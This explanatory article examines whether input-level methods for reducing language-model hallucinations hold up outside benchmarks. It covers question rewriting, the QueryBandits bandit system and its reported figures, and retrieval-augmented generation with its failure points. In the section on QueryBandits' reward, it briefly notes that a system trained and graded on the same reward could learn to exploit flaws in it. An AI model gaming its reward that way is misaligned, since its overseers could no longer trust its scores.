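# Do hallucination-reduction methods for language models work outside benchmarks?

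## What input-level methods are and what it means for a gain to transfer

A language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Its text is fluent and often correct, but it sometimes includes falsehoods, called hallucinations, in the same confident tone as the rest. Of the many methods proposed to reduce hallucinations, input-level methods change only what goes into the model: the wording of the question, the documents that come with it, or the image. Their developers usually report success as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It is harder to establish whether that success carries over to the questions people actually send.

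In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Adding a page that states his date of birth to the input should remove this error, because the model would only have to copy the date. Not every change of input works so well. The words "if you know" were already meant to prevent a guess, but the model still gave a wrong date all three times.

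### Two kinds of hallucination

The term "hallucination" covers two different errors. The model states something as fact that is either false or not supported by the material it was given.

One kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world, which researchers call a factuality error. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of Saudi Arabia and the model answers Jeddah. The capital is Riyadh, so the answer is wrong regardless of any documents the user supplied.

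The other is a faithfulness error, a departure from the supplied material. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021, when the source text says 2019. At the time, the standard meaning of "hallucination" was output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term later widened to cover untrue output in general, as models became more capable and people began asking them questions without supplying a source.

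The two errors can occur separately. A summary is unfaithful but correct if it adds a true fact that isn't in its source. A model can also give a wrong answer that is faithful, by repeating a mistake from a document it received. Readers of a result for an input-level method need to know which error the test measured, because an answer that copies a document's mistake will pass a test that compares answers only with the supplied documents.

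Models guess partly because some facts follow no pattern and appear rarely in the training text, according to Kalai and colleagues. If 20 percent of birthdays appear there exactly once, they expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays after pretraining. Most tests also give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them learns to guess. An input-level method can therefore help by supplying the missing fact or by making the model less likely to guess. In the second case, some of the improvement may come from the model answering fewer questions.

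### Where one can intervene

Developers can try to reduce hallucinations at four stages. In training, they change the model, for instance by rewarding factual answers. At the input, they change the question, documents or image the model receives. During decoding, when the model picks its words one after another, they change how it picks them or edit its internal signals. After the model answers, a checking step compares the text with evidence and corrects or withdraws whatever the evidence doesn't support.

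Surveys group these methods differently. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) separates prompt engineering, which means changing the wording of the input, from retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a document collection and passing the results to the model. Both act before the model answers, so both are input-level methods. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works on methods that leave the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged, and compares how much access to the model each family of methods needs.

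Deployers like input-level methods mainly because they require little access to the model. A company that rents a model over the internet typically sees only the text that goes in and comes out. It cannot retrain the model or read the internal signals that many decoding methods use. Even with full access, decoding methods can be awkward to install. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, had to reimplement one well-known decoding method for Llama 3 because the original code depends on a patched software library that does not work with that model. A method that only edits the question avoids this problem. *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) places such a layer in front of two small Llama models. The layer corrects typing errors, rephrases unclear wording or adds a few facts, then passes the edited question to the model, whose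 weights never change.

"No retraining" applies only to the model that answers, because Shim and colleagues did train the helper models that do the editing. Input-level methods also differ in how much computation they need. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, rate prompt engineering as low and retrieval-augmented generation as high. More important for transfer, they list prompt engineering's dependence on prompt style and model family as a weakness, which suggests that a gain may not carry over when either changes.

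### How to express a gain

Any claim that a method reduces hallucinations is a comparison with a baseline, which is the same model answering the same inputs without the method. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain a hallucination. Abstention means the model declines to answer or replies that it does not know.

A hallucination rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark with human graders, treats a cautious answer as free of hallucination, so a model can lower its rate by being cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. Its stress test consists of 100 questions with no supporting material, and abstention is the only correct response to each. Even a true answer from memory counts as a hallucination under this rule, so a baseline that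 answered every question had a rate of 100 percent. Both rules are defensible for their purpose, but the rates they produce are barely comparable.

Grading answers by hand is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Shim and colleagues gave GPT-5 each answer, along with reference material where the dataset had any, and asked it to label the answer "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". A refusal also had to get one of these labels, most likely "not hallucinated". Judges and scoring rules differ so much between papers that *DreamRealm* (2026), a study of models that answer in text about images, rescores all eleven specialized methods in its comparison under a single protocol instead of copying their published scores.

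With these terms the gain has a short formula. For a set of inputs D,

G(D) = h_baseline(D) − h_method(D)

where h is the hallucination rate. A positive G means that the method helped, and a negative G means that it did harm. Take the smaller of the two models in the test by Shim and colleagues, on 500 examples from a benchmark called HaluEval. The judge passed 68.2 percent of the baseline's answers and 70.2 percent of the answers to edited questions. With refusals in the total, the hallucination rates are 31.8 and 29.8 percent, and G is 2.0 percentage points. A press release could describe the same result as a reduction of about 6 percent, since 2.0 is about 6 percent of 31.8.

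A benchmark measures G for only one D, its own questions. Sun's experiments show how much G can vary between test sets. They include a simple input-level change, an instruction to reason step by step before answering. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, this instruction raised the score by 29.5 points on HaluEval's question-answering part and by 16.0 points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but lowered it by 0.6 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. A developer who had tried only TruthfulQA would have rejected the method. G also depends on the model. On Llama-3-8B, the same instruction raised the TruthfulQA score by 12.0 points.

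G(D) can differ between a benchmark and real use partly because it is an average over the questions in D, so it depends on their mix. Suppose a method that supplies documents lowers the hallucination rate by 30 points on questions about obscure facts. On all other questions, which the model would have answered well unaided, it raises the rate by 5 points because the extra text distracts the model. On a benchmark where 80 percent of the questions are obscure, the gain is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23 points. If only 10 percent of real users' questions are obscure, it is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a change in the mix of questions alone can turn a large gain into a small loss. Benchmarks don't necessarily have the same mix as real users' questions. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) warn in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way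 Forward* that standard evaluations often center on common misconceptions and well-known facts, which can hide how badly models do on rare ones.

A gain transfers when a method that shows it on one set of inputs also shows it on another.

### One question in four conditions

Four sets of inputs matter to someone about to deploy a method. The table shows how one made-up question might appear in each.

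| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Clean benchmark | In what year did the US Food and Drug Administration approve the first Ebola vaccine? |
| Noisy | what yaer did FDA aprove frist ebola |
| Adversarial | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. In which month of 2021 did it do so? |
| Production | hi, my sister is off to Congo with a charity in march and they offered her the ebola jab, is that one properly approved or still a trial?? and since when |

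The clean question has one correct answer, 2019, which a grader can look up. The noisy version has accidental errors: some words are misspelled, and "vaccine", which carried much of the meaning, is missing. The adversarial version has no such errors but was written to mislead. A good answer has to reject the year in the first sentence before it can address the months. Production traffic means the inputs that real users send to a deployed system. In this example, the question is in two parts within a story, and there is no correct answer on file.

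A method that tidies up questions could affect each version differently. The clean version needs no repair, so the method can only leave it unchanged or make it worse. The method may help with the noisy version, provided it restores "vaccine" and not "outbreak". It may improve the wording of the adversarial version without correcting the false year. It may cut the sister and the charity from the production message as irrelevant, which would remove the reason a careful answer would mention more than a date. The same method therefore has four separate gains, and a paper that reports only the gain on clean questions leaves the other three unknown. The conditions also overlap, because real traffic contains typing errors and some hostile messages, in proportions that nobody knows before looking.

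### Two ways for a gain to fail

When a published gain does not show up in use, either the measurement was wrong and there was never a gain, or the gain was real but depended on conditions that have since changed. Sun's study has an example of each. Both examples involve decoding methods, but the same reasoning applies to input-level methods.

The measurement fault appeared in tests of a small trained add-on that shifts the model's choice of words as it writes. Under lax conditions, with training data that overlapped the test questions and a single judge, the add-on appeared to raise the share of answers both true and informative by 7.5 points. Sun then trained the same add-on on unrelated data and ran all 817 TruthfulQA questions. The gain disappeared, and the add-on scored 2.0 points below the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .23). The test could reliably detect only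 effects of about 5 points or more, so this result doesn't prove harm. The overlap looks like the main cause of the original gain, but Sun's figures don't quite settle it, because another run with the same 27 percent overlap scored 1.5 points below its baseline. The choice of judge also mattered, since the add-on scored 1 point above the baseline with one judge model and 21 points below with another.

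DoLA, the decoding method that Sun had to rewrite, is the example of a changed condition. It compares the predictions of a model's early and late layers to favor factual words. The gain originally reported was 12 points on TruthfulQA for LLaMA-7B, which started at about 25 percent. LLaMA-7B is a base model, meaning it has not been trained further to follow instructions. Sun tried seven settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has had that training and starts at about 61 percent, and all seven scored between 58 and 60. Sun tentatively suggests that the later training had already provided much of the improvement such methods can offer. That is plausible, and it would mean that the original gain was real but came from a kind of model that few people now deploy. However, a flaw in the rewritten code could produce the same scores, in which case this too would be a measurement fault.

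Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring the gain again, more carefully, with the original inputs and model. If the gain disappears, changing the deployment will not restore it. If it holds, the next step is to change one condition at a time (the model, the spelling, or the mix of questions) until the gain disappears.

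## Rewriting the question before the model answers

The question is usually the easiest part of the input to change. A developer can add a fixed instruction or have a second model rewrite the question before the main model answers, and users may never notice. How much this helps depends on what is wrong with the question.

### How wording leads to errors

A model tends to fill gaps in a question without saying so and to accept whatever the question assumes. The table gives made-up examples of four common faults in questions.

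| Fault | Question | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | How big is Java? | What is the area of the island of Java? |
| False presupposition | Why did Einstein get the Nobel Prize for relativity? | For which work did Einstein get the Nobel Prize? |
| Missing constraint | What is the minimum wage? | What is the minimum hourly wage for adults in France in 2026? |
| Unusual phrasing | The Eiffel Tower, its building came to an end in which year? | In what year did builders finish the Eiffel Tower? |

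Only the Eiffel Tower question contains all the information needed to rewrite it. To rewrite the others, a rewriter has to know or guess that the user means the island, that Einstein's prize was for something else, and that the user is asking about France in 2026.

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for such faults in 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question and rated the question's risk by how many answers were wrong. Questions that lacked specifics had 2.4 times the odds of a higher risk rating, and questions with complex clauses had 1.8 times the odds. Questions with rare words had only 10 percent higher odds, so unusual vocabulary seems to cause fewer problems for models than for people. These correlations don't show that the faults cause the wrong answers. Vague questions may be harder for other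 reasons, and Watson and colleagues did not fix any of them to see whether the answers improved.

Their data are of little use for judging how models handle false presuppositions, because their tag also covers true assumptions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested false presuppositions directly in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They worded each of about 13,000 claims in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. Models that reason before answering left 26 to 42 percent of the false claims unchallenged on average, and 37 to 70 percent when the wording was most insistent. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *MultiHoax* (2025) collects subtler false-premise questions, on the grounds that recent models easily handle plain ones. Still, the effect of insistence suggests a simple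 rewrite, in which the model is asked the neutral question first and writes the article only if the claim holds.

### Choosing a kind of rewrite

Paraphrasing rewords a question without changing its content, which suits a question that is complete but oddly worded. Simplifying breaks up nested clauses but can cut a condition that matters. Expanding states what the question only implies. The most useful additions are probably explicit constraints. Watson and colleagues recommend naming the time, place or entity, stating the purpose (such as to compare or verify), and specifying which sense of a word is meant. They expect the most benefit for short, open-ended questions, but their recommendations come from correlations, not from a trial.

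Research on provoking hallucinations also supports the advice on constraints. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes editor models that rewrite prompts to provoke hallucinations. One of their two most frequent tactics was to remove context. For example, an editor turned a specific question about an angle cut into a request for a general guide to calculating and cutting roof angles. A rewriter that simplifies questions could remove context by accident. Another tactic was to ask the model to "elaborate" beyond what its source supports, so a rewriter that expands a question should add detail to the question without demanding more detail in the answer.

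Rewriting a question is less risky for a search engine than for a model that receives only the rewritten version, because a search can also use the original. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes a routine that searches with the original question and several variants together, although the extra variants can add noise.

When only the user knows the missing fact, as with the minimum wage, the system should ask for it. Watson and colleagues propose sending risky questions either to a clarifying step or to a document search. Answering a clarifying question takes the user's time, so asking makes sense only when the possible readings lead to different answers. Ordinary benchmarks have no user to reply, so they cannot measure how much asking helps.

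In a false-premise check, a model identifies a question's assumptions and judges whether they are true before answering. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared such checks with direct answering on four benchmarks and found that methods that caught more false premises tended to reject more true ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 94 percent of the false premises in a set of synthetic factual questions but accepted only 76 percent of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it accepted 31 percent of true premises.

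The value of that trade depends on how often users start from a false premise. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false premises in about 13 percent. At that share, the better of the two sets of rates would produce about 12 correct warnings and 21 mistaken ones per 100 questions with one premise each. When Wang and colleagues weighted their own scores by the 13 percent share, answering directly scored best. Their sample is small, and they expect more false premises in medicine and law. A check might be worthwhile there, but the cancer results suggest that the checker may also perform worse in such fields.

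The simplest option is a fixed instruction to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. It suits questions about obscure facts, but it relies on the model detecting when it lacks the answer. The birthday example in the previous section shows how that can fail, and reasoning does not seem to fix this. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), cited by Sathyanathan and colleagues, found that reasoning models were less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions.

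### QueryBandits: learning which rewrite to use

Rephrasing methods from 2023 and 2024 typically applied one kind of rewrite to every question. QueryBandits, from JPMorgan's AI research group, tries to choose the rewrite that suits each question. *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reported the same main results and checked the scoring against 1,000 hand-labelled answers instead of 100.

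The system has five rewrites, each of which is an instruction to GPT-4o:

- Paraphrase changes the wording but keeps every name, number and unit.
- Simplify removes nested clauses and uses short, concrete phrasing.
- Disambiguate replaces vague pronouns and dates with explicit ones.
- Expand spells out scope, period, place or units that the question implies.
- Clarify Terms adds a short definition after technical words.

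Where the question doesn't contain the needed detail, Disambiguate, Expand and Clarify Terms should insert a placeholder instead of guessing.

To choose among them, the system first has GPT-4o describe the question by 17 yes-or-no features.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Structure | Pronouns that point outside the question; several subordinate clauses |
| Situation | Mismatch between question and task; presupposition; indirect phrasing ("Can you pass the salt?") |
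| Vocabulary | Rare words; negation; superlatives; words with several meanings |
| Style | Answerability; excessive detail; request for an opinion; ambiguity |
| Grounding | Clear purpose; constraints; named entities; need for specialist knowledge |

Once the model has answered the rewritten question, the system computes a reward between 0 and 1:

r = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × similarity + 0.1 × overlap

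The judge term is 1 if a GPT-4o judge accepts the answer as correct and 0 otherwise. The similarity term measures how closely the answer's text resembles the reference answer, and the overlap term measures how many of the answer's words also appear in the reference. Cho and colleagues count an answer with a low reward as a hallucination.

The learning problem is what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the slot machine. In each round the learner picks one option and sees the result of that option only. It has to balance using the rewrite that looks best so far against trying others that might be better. Cho and colleagues compared several algorithms for this, and their best performer was Thompson sampling, which William Thompson published in 1933. For every rewrite, the algorithm keeps an estimate of how much each feature adds to the reward, together with a measure of its uncertainty.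 One round has four steps:

1. Record the question's features as a list of zeros and ones, x.
2. For each rewrite a, draw random weights θ_a from a normal distribution with mean μ_a and covariance Σ_a, which express the current estimate and its uncertainty.
3. Use the rewrite with the highest score x·θ_a, obtain the answer and compute its reward r.
4. Update the chosen rewrite only. Its inverse covariance Σ_a⁻¹ grows by xxᵀ/σ², where σ² is the assumed noise in the rewards. Its new mean is the new Σ_a times (old Σ_a⁻¹ × old μ_a + xr/σ²).

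The random draw produces the exploration. A rewrite with an uncertain estimate sometimes gets a high random score and is tried. As results accumulate, its draws stay closer to their mean.

This example uses invented numbers, two rewrites (Simplify and Expand) and two features (specialist knowledge and ambiguity). The question "Who has to report a data breach under EU law?" needs specialist knowledge but is not ambiguous, so x = (1, 0) and only the weight for specialist knowledge counts. That weight is currently estimated at 0.60 for Simplify and 0.50 for Expand, each with a variance of 0.04. The algorithm happens to draw 0.55 for Simplify and 0.71 for Expand, so it chooses Expand despite the lower estimate. The judge accepts the answer, the similarity is 0.8 and the overlap is 0.6, so the reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.90. If σ² is also 0.04, the old estimate and the new result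 count equally. Expand's estimate rises to (0.50 + 0.90)/2 = 0.70 and its variance halves to 0.02. Simplify's values stay the same, so Expand now has the higher estimate for questions of this kind.

### What the tests found

Cho and colleagues tested 15 policies, including no rewriting, the five fixed rewrites and a range of learning algorithms. They used 13 question-answering datasets in 16 set-ups, with about 1,050 questions in each, and GPT-4o answered every question.

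Cho and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o answered the original correctly but failed on one to three of five rewordings with the same meaning. The model could therefore answer every question in the pool, but its answer depended on the wording. In real use, many questions will be too hard for the model or easy in any wording, and rewriting can do little for either kind. When they ran the system on unaltered benchmark questions and allowed it to leave them unchanged, it quickly learned to do so. They attribute this to GPT-4o having memorized the benchmarks. That may be right, but well-edited questions also need less rewriting.

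Regret is the reward of the best available rewrite minus the reward the policy obtained, so lower is better. The regret figures in the table are averages over the 16 set-ups, recalculated from the individual results because the paper's printed averages don't quite match them.

| Policy | Win rate over no rewriting | Reported accuracy | Regret | Accuracy + regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 0.681 | 0.144 | 0.83 |
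| Always Paraphrase | 44.9% | 0.682 | 0.143 | 0.83 |
| Always Simplify | 50.1% | 0.682 | 0.143 | 0.83 |
| Always Disambiguate | 42.4% | 0.661 | 0.165 | 0.83 |
| Always Clarify Terms | 38.2% | 0.658 | 0.168 | 0.83 |
| Always Expand | 27.2% | 0.619 | 0.207 | 0.83 |
| EXP3, a learner that ignores the features | 86.5% | 0.756 | 0.163 | 0.92 |
| Thompson sampling without the features | 81.7% | 0.722 | 0.147 | 0.87 |
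| Thompson sampling with the features | 87.5% | 0.766 | 0.153 | 0.92 |

On average, paraphrasing or simplifying every question did about as well as leaving it alone, and the other three rewrites did worse. Results varied by benchmark. Always simplifying raised the score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 80.7 to 83.4 percent, while always expanding lowered it on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 73.5 to 55.3 percent. A developer therefore has little reason to expect a gain from applying the same rewrite to every question.

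The headline result is an 87.5 percent win rate, meaning that the answer to the rewritten question earned a strictly higher reward than the answer to the original on that share of questions. The win rate doesn't measure how often the model hallucinates, because a win can be tiny and can occur when both answers are correct. Suppose that on 87 of 100 questions both answers are right but the rewritten question's answer is slightly closer in wording to the reference, and on the other 13 the rewrite turns a right answer into a wrong one. The win rate is then 87 percent, but the hallucination rate has risen by 13 points. Cho and colleagues also state that QueryBandits beats Paraphrase by 42.6 percent and Expand by 60.3 percent. These figures are differences between win rates (87.5 − 44.9 and 87.5 − 27.2), not reductions in hallucination.

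The rise in accuracy from 0.681 to 0.766 looks more solid, but the last column of the table casts doubt on it. If accuracy here means average reward, accuracy plus regret should equal the reward of the best available rewrite under every policy. The sum is the same for no rewriting and all five fixed rewrites, but it is 0.04 to 0.09 higher for the learning algorithms in the table. On ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, the sum reaches 1.005 for Thompson sampling with the features, although no reward can exceed 1.

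The likely explanation is that the reported accuracy figures include a bonus of up to 0.1 per question for using a variety of rewrites. The paper adds this bonus in one of its measures, the exploration-adjusted reward, and Thompson sampling exceeds no rewriting by about 12 percent on both that measure and reported accuracy. Without the bonus, Thompson sampling with the features would average about 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 for no rewriting. The win rates may include the bonus as well. They are defined on the plain reward, but a small addition to every score would turn ties into wins, and EXP3, which does not use the question's features, wins nearly as often as the best method.

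Thompson sampling had slightly higher regret with the 17 features than without them, so by that measure the features added nothing. Cho and colleagues attribute the higher regret to trying out rewrites early on. The published averages do include this learning period, so a fully trained system might do better. Even so, the case for choosing a rewrite per question is much weaker than the headline result implies. This is an inference from those averages, and only the records for individual questions could settle it.

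### What the reward needs in production

All three parts of the reward compare the answer with a reference answer, and one part also needs a judge model. Because the same reward is used to train and grade the system, the system could in principle learn to exploit flaws in the reward. It has little room to do so with only five rewrites to choose from, and the reward separated right from wrong answers well on the hand-labelled set. The lack of reference answers for real users' questions is a larger problem.

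A developer could train the system on questions with known answers, freeze the weights and deploy it. It would then need only the features and the rewrites, but it would no longer learn from use, and the quality of its choices would depend on how closely the training questions matched real ones. Another option is a reward that doesn't require a reference answer. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes a method that sends variants of a prompt to several models and has a judge compare the original answer with theirs, sentence by sentence. On a benchmark with human labels, 84 percent of the responses the method flagged contained errors, but it caught only 53 percent of the faulty responses. A system trained with this signal as its reward would therefore get credit for nearly half of its wrong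 answers, including those where all the models make the same mistake.

### When the rewrite changes the question

A rewriter can change the meaning of a question, so that the model correctly answers something the user did not ask. Suppose a user writes, "I'm 34 weeks pregnant with twins, can I still fly?" and the rewriter simplifies this to "Can someone fly at 34 weeks of pregnancy?" Many airlines allow that with one baby but have an earlier cutoff for twins, so the answer "usually yes" would mislead this user.

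Cho and colleagues illustrate their system with an example that has a similar problem. GPT-4o counted 8 integers between 6 and 74/5, which is 14.8. After Expand made the bounds explicit, the model counted 9, the answer they treat as correct. But 9 is right only if "between" includes 6 itself; otherwise the answer is 8. The rewritten question included 6, which happened to match the reference answer.

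On a benchmark, a rewrite that changes the question's meaning often gets a low reward, because the model's answer is scored against the reference answer to the original question. In production there is no reference answer, so the developer needs a separate check. Watson and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if its similarity to the original reached 0.85 on a scale that combines two language-comparison models. A threshold like this removes rewrites that go off topic, but it can miss a small change with large consequences, such as a dropped "not" or a different year, because the two sentences remain almost identical.

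The system should therefore compare the names, numbers, units and negations in the original question with those in the rewrite, and a simple program can do most of this. A second model can list any condition that appears in only one version, which would catch the omission of the twins. If either check finds a difference, the system can fall back on the original question. If the rewrite contains a placeholder, the system can ask the user for the missing detail. Graders testing a rewriter should judge the answer against the user's original question, since a grader who sees only the rewrite would mark the answer about flying as correct.

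## Supplying and filtering documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced under that name in 2020, gives the model passages from a document collection. These can supply facts the model never learned, which rewriting the question cannot do. RAG works well when the model receives the right passage intact, but otherwise the extra text can leave the user worse off than if the model had received no documents.

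### From file to prompt

A RAG system prepares its documents in advance and does the rest of its work when someone asks a question. The table shows these steps for an invented example in which an employee asks, "How much can I spend on a hotel in Oslo?" The answer is in a table in the company's travel policy, a PDF.

| Step | Choice to make | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the file into plain text | Fast text extraction, or slower analysis of the page layout | The Oslo limit ends up in the row for Bergen |
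| Split the text into passages | Length, overlap and where to cut | The heading "per night, excluding breakfast" lands in a different passage |
| Search | Match words or match meaning | The policy calls hotels "accommodation", so a word search misses it |
| Rank the results | Which model reorders them, and how many to keep | Last year's policy comes out above this year's |
| Filter or compress | How strict to be, and whether to keep full passages or a summary | The summary omits a footnote with a lower limit for trainees |
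| Assemble the prompt | Order, labels, and what to do if the answer is missing | The passages lose their dates, so the model can't tell which policy is current |

The first step is to extract text from the documents. A PDF file stores only characters and their positions on the page, so the parser has to work out which of them form a paragraph or a table row. El Bachyr, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering*, compared six parsers on pages from companies' financial reports. The fastest took about 0.003 seconds per page. The slowest, which also runs text recognition and a layout model, took 1.9 seconds. Two simpler parsers nevertheless gave the best search results, one on running text and the other on tables.

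When documents are split into passages, short passages lose their context and long ones bury the answer in other material. One method used a trained model to cut wherever the topic changed. It produced about eight passages per page, compared with about two for the simplest methods, but ranked the right pages only slightly higher than cutting at sentence ends did.

The choice of search method mattered more. Keyword search ranks pages by the words they share with the question. Dense search turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the closest match. On 150 questions about the reports' running text, keyword search ranked a relevant page first for 13 percent of questions, compared with 57 percent for a dense method, E5.

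### Partial evidence and lost abstentions

Documents help most with facts that rarely appeared in a model's training data, such as the birthday in the first section. They also affect how often the model answers. A model that would otherwise have answered "I don't know" may give a confident answer once it has some text on the topic, even if the text doesn't contain the answer.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated these cases by calling a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient, however relevant it is. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains what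 a 404 error means and lists typical causes is relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention the answer, CERN.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient for answering a question, after its labels matched those of human experts on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples. They then tested four models on three question sets. In one set, Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4 percent of the questions came with insufficient context. Tests on such a set partly measure how a model responds without enough evidence to answer.

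With documents, the models gave more correct answers overall but abstained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 percent. Part of that drop is desirable, since a model that always abstains never answers correctly, but answering without sufficient evidence is harmful. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model, gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions without any context and to 66.1 percent with insufficient context. Both percentages are of all questions, including those Gemma refused to answer.

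They don't state whether the two percentages refer to the same questions, and questions with insufficient context are probably harder. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the figures come from Musique and all the wrong answers given without context were to the harder 55.4 percent of questions, the error rate on those questions would still have been only about 18 percent. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more reliably, so developers should repeat the test with the model they plan to use.

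Blocking every answer that rests on insufficient context would also block many correct ones, because the larger models were right on 35 to 62 percent of such questions. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, sometimes the passage supplied the one fact they lacked, and on yes-or-no questions they could guess. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models still gave, this raised the correct share by 2 to 10 percent.

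Another remedy is to search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching until it has enough context. If a user asks for the specifications of the server used in a project, the first search may find only the server's ID number. A second search can use that number to find the specifications. Google sells this system, so buyers have reason to test whether the extra searches help with their own questions.

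A passage can pass a sufficiency check and still be false. Rashtchian and Juan mention a test question about how many food allergens require labeling in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023. An older page listing eight would pass as sufficient, and the model would give an answer that is faithful to the page but outdated. If the search also returns a newer page, the model needs the dates of both to choose between them. Old versions in an ordinary collection can cause the same error as a false passage planted by an attacker.

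### Distracting passages

Even when the search finds the right passage, it usually returns others as well. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how much these can mislead a model. They gave the model a question with a single irrelevant passage and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. For a question q and a passage p, the distracting effect is

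DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability that the model abstains as instructed. A passage that the model always recognizes as useless scores 0, and one that always draws an answer scores 1.

Amiraz and colleagues then placed such a passage next to the correct one and averaged the results over both orders. They tested seven open models on questions people had typed into Google. A passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered the models' accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and one with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent, even though its input always included the correct passage.

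In one of their examples, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage, which a language model wrote for the experiment, mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but calls the connection a popular misconception. A small model, Falcon-3-3B, still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Real document collections contain plenty of similar text, such as pages that debunk a myth or describe a rejected proposal.

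Many systems use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each search result and reorders the results. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages near the top were more distracting after reranking than before. This makes sense, because an irrelevant passage has to look very relevant for both models to rank it highly. Reranking also moves correct passages up, so the finding doesn't show that it is harmful on balance. But developers can't assume that the irrelevant passages that remain after a better search will be harmless.

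Text on a completely different topic tends to do less damage. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier research in which some off-topic documents even improved the answers. Adding random pages to a benchmark prompt is therefore a weak test of whether a system can handle bad search results. It is better to test with near misses from the system's own search.

The correct passage alone doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Joren and colleagues found wrong answers even when the context was sufficient, in all three question sets. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had people check answers sentence by sentence against the supplied text, marking sentences that the text contradicted or whose content it didn't mention. About 35 percent of the answers contained a hallucination. Chen and colleagues deliberately selected questions on which a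 large model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer, so this figure is not an estimate of how often RAG systems fail.

### Errors in the parsed text

The text that reaches the model may differ from the text on the page. Scanned pages need optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of text into characters. The usual measure of OCR quality is the share of characters or words it gets right, which treats all mistakes alike. If the software drops one "not" from a 2,000-character page, the transcript is still 99.8 percent accurate, but a rule may now have the opposite meaning. *ParseBench-2* (2026) instead grades mistakes by severity, and its critical category includes dropped negations, wrong digits and altered names.

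*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) includes a shipping document on which the parser GLM-OCR changed the total from USD 426,370 to USD 420,370. Neither a person nor a machine would ordinarily find the second number odd. The parser correctly copied the amount written out in words, so a program that compares the words with the figures could catch this error.

Formatting can also carry meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone crossed out a delivery period of 90 days and wrote in 60, and replaced a daily penalty of $5,000 with $2,000. The OCR software read every character correctly but lost the crossing-out. The model received "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day", and its answer attributed the confusion to drafting errors.

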